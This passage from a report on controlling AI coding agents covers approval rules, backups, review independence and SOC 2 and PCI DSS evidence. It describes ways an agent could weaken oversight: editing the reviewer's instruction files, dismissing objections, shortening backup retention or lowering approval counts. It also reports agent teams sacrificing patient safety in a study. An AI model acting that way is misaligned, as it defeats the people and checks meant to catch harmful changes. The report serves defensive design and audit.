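Evidence from real projects is less alarming than the benchmark results, though it mostly measures other things. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, October 2026) examined 349,156 infrastructure change requests opened in public repositories between January 2025 and May 2026. About 11% involved agents. In nearly three quarters of those, only traces in the commits revealed the agent's involvement, and the request usually came from a developer's account. These "silent" requests had a median length of 302 lines, compared with 71 for people's requests.

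An AI model labelled what each request did, and the researchers corrected its totals using a human-checked sample. They estimate that 14.2% of silent agent requests and 9.8% of human requests gave someone broader permissions, but the margin of error is too wide to establish a difference. Changes that might destroy stored data were less common among agents (4.5% of silent requests and 1.6% of openly labelled ones) than among people (8.5%). Barrak and colleagues call that result tentative because their validation sample contained only three such changes.

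The payments rename is a refactoring, a reorganisation that is meant to leave the running systems unchanged. The model flagged 15.2% of agents' refactorings as possibly destructive. That figure is also tentative, but it is a good reason to compute a plan even for a change described as tidying up.

The study also compared 2,645 pairs of agent and human requests from the same repositories. It looked for "sustainability smells", which are signs of waste or poor upkeep, most often a missing remote store for the recorded state. Agents' requests introduced them in 10.4% of cases and human requests in 10.3%. Because these smells don't measure security, the similar rates are no evidence that agents' changes are as secure as people's.

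Requests that mix application code with infrastructure, as the payments change does, may get less attention when an agent writes them. In another October study, *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) examined such requests in two collections of merged work from June and July 2025. In the matched samples, between 43% and 56% of the agents' mixed requests merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author, typically within about half an hour. The figure for people was 19%, based on only 79 requests.

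In the larger collection, other mixed requests took a median of 16.6 hours to merge, compared with 3.5 hours for similar requests that changed only application code. But the median difference within matched pairs was under an hour, so the typical delay was much smaller than the gap between those two medians. The smaller collection showed no clear delay.

Soualhi and Suleiman call their study causal, but teams choose which work to give an agent, and matching requests by size and type can't fully correct for that. Fewer than 10% of the mixed requests touched files that create cloud resources. Most changed pipeline files, so the results may not apply to database changes. A payments company could still address the risk with little effort by requiring infrastructure edits to come in a separate request with the plan attached. A reviewer would then see the database deletion at the top of the page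 without having to find the rename among changes to a query.

### Backups beyond the agent's reach

If all these checks fail, the company needs a copy of its data that the agent's credentials cannot delete. PocketOS had backups, but they were in the volume that its agent deleted. It is safer to copy each backup to a separate cloud account with its own administrators. A retention lock in that account can stop anyone from deleting or overwriting a copy for a set period, such as 35 days. The pipeline has permission to add copies but not to remove them.

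A replica, a second database that continuously copies the first, helps if a machine fails but cannot replace a backup, because it also copies an agent's deletions and wrong amounts within seconds. The company has to keep backups for longer than such errors are likely to go unnoticed. If the finance department finds wrong fees after three weeks and the company keeps backups for only 14 days, every remaining copy contains the error.

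Backup settings are often defined in the same infrastructure files as the database. An agent trying to reduce storage costs could cut the retention period from 35 days to 1 with a one-line edit. Terraform would list this as an in-place update, so the deletion rule above would allow it. The policy engine needs another rule that blocks any change that shortens the retention period or turns off deletion protection. The lock in the separate account should be defined outside these files.

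The company also has to practise restoring its data. It can load a recent backup into an isolated environment, compare a day's total with the finance department's figure and record how long the restore takes. The rehearsal should include Terraform, because a restored database is usually a new object that Terraform's recorded state does not list. Someone has to link it to the `payments` entry with Terraform's import command, or the next plan may create another empty database.

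## When should a person approve, and what does the approval cover?

Several of the checks described so far refer a change to a person, for example when an agent has altered a test or a plan lists a security setting as unknown. A company also has to decide how many of its ordinary changes should wait for approval. It can have a person approve every change to production or only the risky ones, or it can have people approve rules in advance and let the pipeline deploy any change that satisfies them.

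### Approving every change

The best argument for requiring a person to approve every change is that nobody has to predict which changes are dangerous. The database rename looked like tidying up, so a company that reviewed only risky-looking changes might not have reviewed it. A person can also notice that the request itself was a mistake, which tests and scans rarely detect. NIST follows this approach in its demonstration, and the sign-off rule that Amazon disputes would have applied a version of it to AI-assisted changes.

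The argument assumes that the approver reads the change. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of change requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% before the push to double output to about 21% by the end. People approved about half of all requests without a comment throughout. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. The median request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. A reviewer may have read the code before silently approving it, since a small, correct change may need no comment. Still, it looks as if reviewers could give careful attention to only a limited number of requests, and gave very little to the extra ones.

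Approval also takes time. In the larger collection that Soualhi and Suleiman examined, agents' requests that mixed code with infrastructure took a median of 49.8 hours to merge when a maintainer stepped in, compared with 26 minutes when nobody did. Maintainers probably step in on the harder requests, so review explains only part of the difference.

Scrutiny also varies by author. In data from mid-2025, Soualhi and Suleiman found that among contributors with no formal link to a project, 82.7% of people's requests received a review but only 63.6% of agents' requests did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a smaller gap in open repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower.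 That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. But it was already only about 50% for these people in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents can't fully explain the low rate.

In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 79% of developers used AI to understand a request or guide their review, but only 13% used it to decide which requests most needed their attention. The interviews suggest that the rising volume of requests leads people to adopt AI review, but the results do not show that AI review removes that problem.

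### Approving by risk

The argument for basing approval on risk is that it directs people's limited attention to where a mistake would do the most harm. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which requests can skip human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

Suppose a company has 600 changes a month and 10 reviewers who can each spend 20 hours a month reviewing them. Each change gets 20 minutes. If volume and reviewers then grow as they did in the study (3.1 times and 1.5 times), 15 reviewers have just under 10 minutes for each of 1,860 changes. If only 15% of the changes need a person to review them, the reviewers can spend more than an hour on each of those 279.

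Sorting could let a harmful change through without review. Suppose, for illustration, that a hurried reviewer catches 30% of dangerous changes and an unhurried one catches 60%. Sorting then stops more dangerous changes than hurried review of everything only if it sends more than half of them to a person. A company would have to estimate its own catch rates, perhaps by planting known faults in test requests.

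A company can sort changes by whether it could undo them, how much of the service they reach and what data they could expose, alter or delete. The payments company might sort its changes as follows.

| Change | Can the company undo it? | Reach | Data at risk | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a spelling mistake on a help page | Yes, in minutes | One page | None | None, if the checks pass |
| Return to the previous version of the service | Yes | All customers | None, if the database has the same structure | Given in advance |
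| Speed up the payments query | Yes, but not decisions based on wrong totals | All shops | Payment totals | One person besides the requester |
| Add the caching package | It can remove the package but not recover stolen data | The payments service | Anything the service can read | One person besides the requester |
| Rename the database, with a plan that shows no deletion | Yes | The payments service | None, if the plan is right | Someone who has read the plan |
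| Rename the database, with a plan that deletes it | Only from a backup | The payments service | All payments | Blocked, unless the data's owner grants an exception |
| Edit the pipeline or the approval rules | It can restore the files but may not be able to undo what got through | Every later change | Potentially everything | The pipeline's owner |

The worst answer should decide the outcome. If a team instead scored each of the three questions from 1 to 3 and added the scores, permanently deleting one shop's old receipts might score 3 for reversibility and 1 for each of the other two, a total of 5. A routine edit that scored 2 on every question would total 6 and get more scrutiny than the deletion.

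The sorting should use facts that the agent cannot choose, such as the computed plan, the permissions requested and the files changed. The agent's own description isn't enough, because an agent that classes the rename as harmless will describe it that way. File names are only a rough guide, since the same file can contain a good query and one that leaks every shop's totals. If a fact is missing, the change should go to a person.

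### Approving the rules in advance

A company can go further and have people approve rules instead of individual changes. The people who know the system best can then study a rule once, without other requests waiting, and the gate applies it the same way at any hour. This suits frequent actions that the company understands well, such as the rollback that Anthropic's insurer approved in advance.

GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets teams run Copilot's workflows without the usual human approval. GitHub says the approval protects workflows that may have access to secrets, but slows the agent down when it needs test results. Skipping it seems reasonable if the workflows only run tests and hold no secrets, and unwise if any of them can deploy.

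A rule covers only what the people who wrote it thought of, which is why the deletion rule for plans missed the shortened backup period. A person should therefore read a random sample of the changes that went through automatically. In the example above, a 5% sample of the 1,581 unreviewed changes would be about 79 a month.

The evidence that less human review does no harm is thin. He and colleagues found no rise in reverts after the company began approving some requests automatically, but they did not measure defects, production incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. They also did not compare the three approaches, so choosing between them is still mostly a matter of judgement.

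A company that deploys ten times a week can probably have a person approve every change, because sorting out which ones need approval would save little work. With hundreds of changes a week, reviewers tend to approve without reading. It then seems better to approve routine changes automatically by rule and have a person review those that are hard to undo.

### Why the requester should not be the only approver

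An engineer who asks an agent for a change is close to being the author of that change. They chose the task, and they will read the result with the same assumptions they had when they wrote the request. If they believe renaming the database is harmless, they will probably approve the rename. Letting one person both instruct the agent and approve its work also creates a risk of fraud. An employee could divert payments without anyone else seeing the code, and so could an attacker who had taken over that employee's account.

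The main code hosts now have rules for when the person who asked an agent for a change also approves it. GitHub does not count that person's approval towards the number a repository requires, according to its *Review output from Copilot*, so the rule has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals.

In *Composite identity*, GitLab, another code host, describes a single token that combines the agent's service account with the person who asked for the work. The agent can do only what both the account and the person are allowed to do, and the records still show that an agent acted. GitLab's *Composite Identity* guide for its own developers requires the author of a merge request (GitLab's name for a change request) to be the person. If the agent's account were the author, the person could approve the request and get round the ban on approving their own work.

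Scheduled automations are an exception because they run with no human user. If an agent updates the payments service's packages every Monday, the platform has no requester to exclude. The team should name whoever wrote the agent's instructions as the owner and bar that person from being the only approver.

A reviewer who spots a bug in the agent's query may fix it in the same request and then approve the result, including their own fix. GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* describes an option that stops anyone who has added commits to a request from approving it. GitLab's *Merge request approvals* explains that customers who run their own GitLab server, or rent a dedicated one, can set these limits for the whole server so that a project's maintainers can't relax them. Both features require a paid plan.

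On GitHub, a reviewer can block a merge by requesting changes, but if that reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the objection. An agent's account often has write permission, so the agent may be able to dismiss the objection itself. A team can restrict dismissals to named people, and it should leave the agent off the list.

The right approver may not be a programmer. On GitHub, the reviews a branch requires must come from people with write permission, but a deployment reviewer needs only read access. Someone responsible for payments data could therefore approve a deployment without being able to edit the code.

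### Can a second agent be the second approver?

Until recently, GitHub's AI reviewer could only comment on pull requests. In September, GitHub announced that Copilot's approval can count towards the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and new commits cancel Copilot's approval as they would a person's.

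A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's full review to changes written by Copilot's cloud agent and removed the limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines per reviewable request. The September announcement mentions no exception for Copilot's own changes. If GitHub counts Copilot's approvals of those changes, a repository that requires one approval could accept it from Copilot but not from the engineer who asked for the work. A team should test what its settings allow before turning the feature on.

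Independence also depends on what the reviewer reads. According to GitHub, Copilot takes its custom instructions from the branch under review so that people can test changes to the instructions before merging them. An agent that edits those instructions can therefore influence the review of its own work, even unintentionally. A team should require a person's approval for any change to the instruction files, which include `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `REVIEW.md`, and exclude them from the paths that Copilot may approve.

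Tests by Sun and colleagues showed that a second agent is still worth having as an extra check, but it's less clear that adding agents makes anyone take responsibility for the whole change. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same task to a single agent and to a team of nine, with one project manager and eight coders.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Discharging the rest at $500 each would bring the average to $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

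Teams often gave up far more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. On a second task, which involved a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on one task, therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team will do on another task.

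The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member assumes a problem is someone else's job. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they found harm, they were less likely to fix it. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker for the recommender.

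Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority over the whole system, and have the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

A company that uses a team of agents for the payments service could copy this by assigning one agent to check the query, the package and the rename together. But the safety lead in the experiment could edit any file, which makes it an author, so a person outside the team should still give the final approval.

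Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and every agent in a team used the same one, so the results don't show whether a reviewer from another vendor would do better. Their tasks involved no deployments and no human approvers, so the results also don't show whether a person at the end would have caught the failures. The study by He and colleagues included human reviewers, but it counted reviews and comments without testing what the reviewers could catch. Neither study measured how often an approval stops a dangerous change from reaching production.

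### What the approval covers

Even a careful approval covers only what the person reviewed. New commits to a change request can add code the approver hasn't seen, so the approval should lapse when they arrive, as OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends. A similar problem arises when a person approves a deployment or gives an agent standing permission to run a command.

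Suppose a reviewer approves `deploy.yml`, the workflow file that deploys the payments infrastructure. This file only runs Terraform, which reads the definitions of the database and its permissions from other files. If the gate records only the digest of `deploy.yml` and someone later edits the permissions, the digest still matches and the gate accepts the old approval.

*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) measured how often the other files a run reads change while the approved file stays the same. Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories, choosing one file in each that a person might approve and tracing the other files that the run would read. Of the 542 commits that changed any of these files, 296 (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged. All of them were ordinary development, with no attacker involved.

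One repository supplied 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen also chose repositories where the approved file relies on other files, so a typical project may differ. The count includes harmless edits, so it measures how often an approval no longer matches what will run, but not how often the difference is dangerous.

An approval can cover more than one file, but wider coverage means asking people to approve more often. The table shows four options applied to the commits in the study.

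| What the approval is tied to | Commits that require a new approval, of 5,251 | Relevant changes it misses, of 542 |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a command | 0 | 542 |
| One file | 246 | 296 |
| Every file the run reads | 542 | 0, if the list is complete |
| The whole commit | 5,251 | 0 |

For a single deployment, a commit is the best thing to approve. The reviewer approves one snapshot of the repository, and the pipeline deploys exactly that snapshot. The pipeline must fetch the snapshot by its digest, because a branch name may point to newer code by the time the job starts.

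A standing approval can't be tied to a single commit, because it would end with the next one, even if that only corrected a help page. Tying it to every file the run reads means asking for approval again after about one commit in ten. That share ranges from 2% of commits for the policy rules in the study to 47% for pipeline steps that other workflows reuse. Asking again after one commit in ten seems reasonable for an action that could delete data.

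Choosing the files an approval should cover is harder than computing their digest. Hossen asked two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to do both. The combined digest was correct in 61 of the 62 resulting records, and 59 records included every required file. But in 16 attempts at the same Terraform deployment, the agents chose five different sets of files. Two of Claude Code's records included none of the 42 Terraform files. Both had correct digests, so a gate that relied on the agent's list would have accepted any later change to the infrastructure.

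The agents were no better at recognising when a single file was enough. When Hossen let them report that an approval needed more than one file, they reported this in 15 of 16 attempts at a task that needed only one.

The gate should therefore compute the digest itself and get the list of files from a source it can check. The deployment tool may record which files it used, as Terraform does in a saved plan. The team can also keep a reviewed list in the repository, or cover whole directories. Covering directories is simple but includes irrelevant files. In one of Hossen's cases, the agents covered 62 files this way, while Hossen had identified 43 by hand. Covering directories can also miss relevant files. In two of the three multi-file cases, one relevant file was outside the main directories.

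The list has to include the settings that decide when a person must approve. In a local copy of one public project, Hossen lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from 1 to 0 by changing one number in a settings file. The policy program that read the number was unchanged, so a check on that program alone still passed. A check that covered both files rejected the edit.

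Even a complete list covers only files in the repository, not the packages that the build downloads, the machine that runs the job or what already exists in the cloud. For the payments change, the approval should therefore be tied to the digests of the commit, the finished image and the saved infrastructure plan.

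## How do the gates support a SOC 2 report?

The records that tie an approval to a commit, an image and a plan help the payments company control its releases, but its customers never see them. The customers are shops that trust the company with their takings, and the larger ones may ask for a SOC 2 report before signing a contract. The gates can supply much of the evidence for the part of the report that covers changes.

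### An opinion on controls the company chose

The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, publishes the criteria for SOC 2. A company designs controls that it believes meet them, and an independent accountant tests those controls and gives an opinion. The criteria don't require any particular gate, so two companies with quite different pipelines can get a favourable opinion. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, the term "compliance" is never used in SOC 2 examinations, although vendors often promise it.

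Discourse's *CDCK 2026 Type 2 SOC 2 Final Report* (2026) contains the usual auditor's report, management statement, system description and test tables. A customer who wants to know whether agents can deploy code should read the description and the tables, because the auditor's opinion covers only the controls listed there.

A Type I report gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period. For Prog Leasing (2026), a lease-to-own company, that period was July 2024 to June 2025. The payments company could support a Type I report with its branch rules as they stood on 30 June. For a Type II report, it would have to show that the rules applied all year and that people followed them.

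### Which criteria cover an agent's change?

The main criterion is CC8.1, currently the only one on change management. Under the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), a company meets CC8.1 if it authorises, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves and implements changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures to meet its objectives. CC8.1 therefore covers the database rename, even though the rename never enters the artefact. It also covers a command that an agent runs directly in production.

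Several criteria on access and monitoring also matter here.

| Criterion | Subject | What it means for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| CC6.1 | Access controls that protect systems and data | No production credentials where the agent can find them |
| CC6.2 | Authorising users before they get credentials, and removing access later | A named owner for the agent's account, and a date to review or close it |
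| CC6.3 | Access by role, with least privilege and separation of duties | No power to approve its own changes or edit the gate |
| CC7.1 | Detecting risky configuration changes and newly disclosed flaws | Alerts on changed settings, and daily checks of deployed software |
| CC7.2 | Monitoring for signs of attacks or errors | Alerts on unusual commands and emergency bypasses |

Agents that borrow people's accounts weaken the evidence for most of these. 三村 (2026), in *AIエージェントでSOC 2のアクセス管理に盲点 人間のIDを借りるエージェントをどう監査するか*, calls this a blind spot in SOC 2 access management and says companies should review, among other things, how agents are retired. An agent's account can easily stay open after its project ends, because there is no employee departure to prompt anyone to close it.

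Each criterion comes with "points of focus", which suggest what a good control might include. The AICPA revised these in 2022 without changing the criteria. Under the revised point on deploying changes, companies are to consider separating duties, for example by stopping one user from both developing a change and putting it into production. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* states this point more strictly, as ensuring that nobody can approve or test their own work, and calls the revised points new control requirements.

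A company doesn't have to meet every point of focus in the Trust Services Criteria, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) and Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. A two-person startup could replace separation of duties with another control, such as having an outsider review every deployment afterwards. But an auditor will probably ask any company that leaves out separation of duties what it does instead.

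Agents make this point harder to apply, because "one user" can mean one account or one person. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for the payments change, the agent commits it under its own account and the engineer approves it. A test that only compares the author's name with the approver's will pass the change because the accounts differ, so the auditor also needs to know who asked for the work.

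### What evidence does each gate produce?

As they run, the gates produce records that the auditor can check, so the company doesn't have to reconstruct them later.

| Record | What it can show | What the auditor still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Branch and environment settings | The checks and approvals that a change needed | Who could bypass or switch off the rules, and whether anyone did |
| Test and scan results | Which checks ran on a commit, and their results | Whether the gate accepted skipped checks as passes |
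| Approvals | Who approved which version, and when | Whether the approver had also requested the change |
| Signatures and provenance | Which build produced the artefact | Whether anything verified them before deployment |
| Saved infrastructure plan | What the tool intended to create, change and delete | Whether the pipeline applied that same plan |
| Deployment logs | What reached production, when and through which account | Whether the logs include changes made outside the pipeline |
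| Exceptions and bypasses | Who waived which rule, for what reason and until when | Whether the waiver followed the company's emergency process |

The last row can cause confusion because auditors use "exception" to mean that a control failed their test. A documented emergency release is not necessarily a failure, since the points of focus for CC8.1 include a process for emergency changes. The company should distinguish permitted cases from failed tests in its records, for instance by calling the permitted cases "waivers".

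Pipeline services often delete logs after a few months unless a customer changes the setting, so a company with a year-long Type II period could find in June that it has no test results from the previous autumn. It should copy the records to storage where nobody, including the agents whose work they describe, can alter them.

### Tracing one change

An auditor can test whether these records fit together by starting from something that reached production and working backwards. Suppose the auditor picks the deployment of the payments change at 14:10 on 12 March. A complete trail would run as follows:

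1. The deployment log gives the image's digest, the time and the pipeline job that deployed it.
2. The provenance for that digest identifies the build workflow and the commit.
3. The commit leads to a change request, which shows that the agent wrote the code under its own account.
4. A ticket names the engineer who asked for the work and the person who authorised it.
5. The test and scan results carry the digest of the same commit.
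6. A second engineer approved the change after the agent's last edit and before the merge.
7. A separate record gives the digest of the infrastructure plan, its approver and the result of applying it.

The auditor would not find the database rename by tracing the image alone. If the company recorded step 7 in another system with no reference to the change request, the trail would look complete even though that step was missing.

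Squashing the branch can also break the audit trail, because the commit in step 2 is then a new one, while the approval in step 6 was given for the agent's original commits. The pipeline should record which original commits went into the new one and rerun the required tests on it.

An agent could gather these records in minutes, but the auditor should get them from the systems that produced them. A summary written by the agent would show only what the agent reported, and might leave out the rename for the same reason a reviewer missed it.

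### What can a sample of 25 changes miss?

Auditors usually can't trace every change by hand, so they test a sample. Suppose the payments company made 7,200 changes in the year and 2% of them, or 144, bypassed the gate. The auditor picks 25 at random. Each has a 98% chance of being one that went through the gate, so the chance that all 25 did is 0.98 multiplied by itself 25 times:

0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60

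The auditor would miss all 144 bypasses about 60% of the time. The next table gives the chance of finding none for other bypass rates and sample sizes.

| Share of changes that bypassed the gate | Sample of 25 | Sample of 60 | Sample of 149 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% | 22% |
| 2% | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% | Almost none |

The auditor would need to trace 149 changes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bypass at the 2% rate. A clean sample of 25 rules out, with 95% confidence, only bypass rates above about 11%, or roughly 800 changes at this company. Such a sample is reasonable evidence that people usually follow the process, but weak evidence that nobody deletes a database outside it.

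**Testing the settings.** A gate applies the same rule to every change that reaches it, so an auditor can learn more from testing the rule than from examining another 100 changes. The auditor can read the settings, see who has permission to bypass the gate, and watch it reject a test change that has no approval. These checks show how the gate works on the day of the test.

For a Type II report, the auditor also needs the history of the settings. Suppose an administrator turned off the approval rule for two hours in March so that an agent could finish an urgent job. A screenshot taken in June would show the rule turned on. The log of settings changes would show when it was off, and the auditor could then examine everything that merged during those two hours.

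**Testing the list.** An auditor's sample can only include changes that are on the list it is drawn from. If the company provides a list of merged change requests, a command that an agent sent straight to the cloud provider won't be on it, and the auditor would miss that command even after tracing all 7,200 entries. EY notes that the 2022 revision added points of focus on the completeness and accuracy of information, and an auditor has good reason to check the list of changes for both.

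The auditor should start with lists from the production side, such as the cluster's record of deployed images and the cloud provider's log of commands. A program can compare these lists with everything the gate approved. If production ran 7,240 different images in the year and the gate approved 7,200 of them, someone has to explain the other 40. The auditor should compare direct commands with approved plans and emergency records in the same way.

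This comparison covers every change in the logs, so it avoids the sampling problem for bypasses. It can still miss a command if someone with enough access turned off the logging first. It also can't show whether the approvers read what they approved. To check that, the auditor can look at how long each review in the sample of 25 took, what the reviewer asked and whether the agent's answer made sense.

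### Superficial audits

Auditors vary considerably in how much of this they do. Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that collect evidence for SOC 2, and some promise results in weeks or even hours. Many also refer customers to accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports. In the Journal of Accountancy article, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman says some firms' reports are identical apart from the client's logo. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, writes of "SOC audit mills" and urges boards to question their reliability.

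The accountants quoted in that article work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, so they have a commercial reason to complain. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. A tool that reads settings directly from GitHub does give better evidence than a folder of screenshots, and the accountants welcome that use.

An auditor who checks only the tool's dashboard can miss ways around a gate. AAFCPAs' *SOC Reports* (2026) warns against treating dashboards and policies as stand-ins for how controls work in practice. A dashboard might show a green tick because the main branch requires one approval, even though administrators can bypass the rule and an agent works through an administrator's account. The Journal of Accountancy article also warns that rushed examinations may rely too heavily on inquiry, which means taking the client's word. An engineer might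 honestly say that agents cannot deploy, unaware that a token on a colleague's laptop would let them.

The profession has responded mainly through peer review, in which one accounting firm checks another's work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert, which says examining a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If there are warning signs, such as deadlines that look unreasonable, the reviewer may select about five engagements and check whether risk assessments, control designs, sample sizes and tests are identical across them. A firm that fails may have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its completed work.

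Some similarity between clients' SOC 2 reports is legitimate, since many companies use the same GitHub settings and an auditor can test them in the same way. Identical risk assessments are harder to defend if one client's agents only propose code and another's can restart production servers.

The AICPA has also warned auditors about their contracts with tool vendors. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists terms that could threaten an auditor's independence or ability to meet professional standards, including terms that let the vendor set the audit fee or deadline, or charge the auditor for access to evidence. It advises auditors to refuse or leave an arrangement if they can't resolve such problems. These steps date from 2026, so it's too early to tell whether they have made reports more reliable. Meanwhile, a customer can read the tests in a report to see whether the auditor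 examined the gate's settings and the source of the change list.

### The AICPA's draft criteria for 2027

In October 2026 the AICPA proposed the first major rewrite of the criteria since 2017, and it is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If it adopts the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that begin on or after 31 December 2027, but can be used earlier. Varner (2026), writing for Schellman, stresses that the text may still change.

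In *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, written for Secureframe, a vendor of SOC 2 tools, Fitzgerald (2026) reports that the total would fall from 61 criteria to 50, but change management would grow from one criterion to three. Fitzgerald predicts that this will bring more specific expectations about how companies authorise, test and approve changes.

| Subject | Current series | Proposed series |
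|---|---|---|
| Access | CC6, with 8 criteria | CC5, with 6 |
| System operations, including monitoring | CC7, with 5 | CC6, with 2 |
| Change management | CC8, with 1 | CC7, with 3 |
| Vendors | CC9, with 2, one of them on business disruption | CC8, with 1 |

The new numbers could cause mistakes. "CC8.1" now refers to changes but would refer to vendors under the draft, so a company that labels its gate records with criterion numbers should also include the year of the criteria.

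The draft adds AI to the points of focus, which are optional in the same sense as before, and does not create a separate criterion for it. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the new points deal with how a company oversees its AI, checks how its models behave, handles training data and tells people when AI produced an output. They also cover manipulated prompts, poisoned data and the risks of automated decisions. Fitzgerald cites an analysis that found AI language in 17 of the 50 proposed criteria.

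Some of these points would apply directly to the payments change. Under access controls, one point covers prompt injection and another covers AI tools that staff use without permission. The proposed vendor criterion includes a point on evaluating third-party components, which the draft defines to include software, AI models and plugins. That point would cover both the coding agent and the caching package it chose.

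The AI topics that Umesh and Fitzgerald list don't settle whether an agent counts as a separate person when a company divides duties, or whether one agent may approve another's change. Fitzgerald also reports that guidance on applying the criteria to AI components is still being written. KPMG tells auditors and companies that they need to understand when AI, including AI used in development, is relevant to an examination. A sensible dividing line might be whether the agent can change production or the gate. A tool that only suggests code for a person to submit probably needs no controls beyond those on any other change.

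A second set of proposals would update the description criteria, which govern how a company describes its system in the report. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, reported in November that the AICPA was seeking comments on the proposals. A customer can't judge a control on an agent without knowing what the control is meant to restrain. Whatever the final wording, a useful description would therefore state which agents can reach production, through which accounts, and which of their actions need approval. The 2022 guidance already asks for enough detail to give readers a reasonable understanding of the system's scope, technology and related controls.

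### The AICPA's offering with AIUC

In October 2026, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a separate assurance certification for AI. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The certification is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

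The payments company might one day ask the vendor of its coding agent for such a certificate, much as the shops ask the company for a SOC 2 report. A good result could give the company some confidence in the vendor's product. The company's own auditor would still have to test whether the company had given the agent a narrow role, protected the main branch and kept the production password off the engineer's laptop, because the certificate would not show this.

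## How do the gates support PCI DSS?

PCI DSS sets specific requirements for protecting payment card data, so it gives the payments company less choice than SOC 2, where the auditor tests controls the company chose for itself. The company's gates can meet some of these requirements directly and supply evidence for others. The company also has to work out how rules written with people in mind apply to an agent.

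### Who and what the standard covers

The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) writes the standard. According to PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), who must comply is up to the organisations that run compliance programmes, such as card brands and acquirers (the banks that process card payments for merchants).

The current version of PCI DSS is 4.0.1, published in June 2024. It added no requirements to version 4.0 and became the only active version at the end of that year. Some requirements in both versions, including an inventory of software components and limits on service accounts, were optional until 31 March 2025. *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Malone, 2026) shows that PCI SSC was still publishing material for version 4.0.1 in July 2026. PCI SSC has also begun work on the next version, and its *Request for Comments*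 invited suggestions on AI.

The requirements apply to the cardholder data environment, meaning the systems, people and processes that handle card data, plus any systems with unrestricted connections to them. They also apply to anything else that could affect the security of that data. The standard's examples include code repositories and tools that deploy to this environment, so the company's GitHub repository and pipeline are in scope even if neither holds card numbers.

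PCI DSS doesn't mention AI, as a panel in SecurityMetrics' *Raising Your Compliance Ceiling as AI Raises the Stakes* pointed out, but it covers software, which includes agents. A system is out of scope only if it could not affect the security of card data even after an attacker had taken it over. An agent with a production key is therefore clearly in scope. An agent that can only open change requests is a less clear case, because a gate separates it from the data. But reviewers miss problems, so it is safer to treat any agent that writes to this repository as in scope.

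If the agent runs on its vendor's servers, the vendor may also count as a third-party service provider. The company would then have to check the vendor's PCI DSS compliance status at least once a year under Requirement 12.8, but it can meet that requirement even if the vendor isn't compliant.

The table shows how far the gates help with each group of requirements.

| Requirement | Gate or record that helps | What remains for the company to do |
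|---|---|---|
| 6.2.3: review code before release | Required reviews and code scans | Correct the flaws they find |
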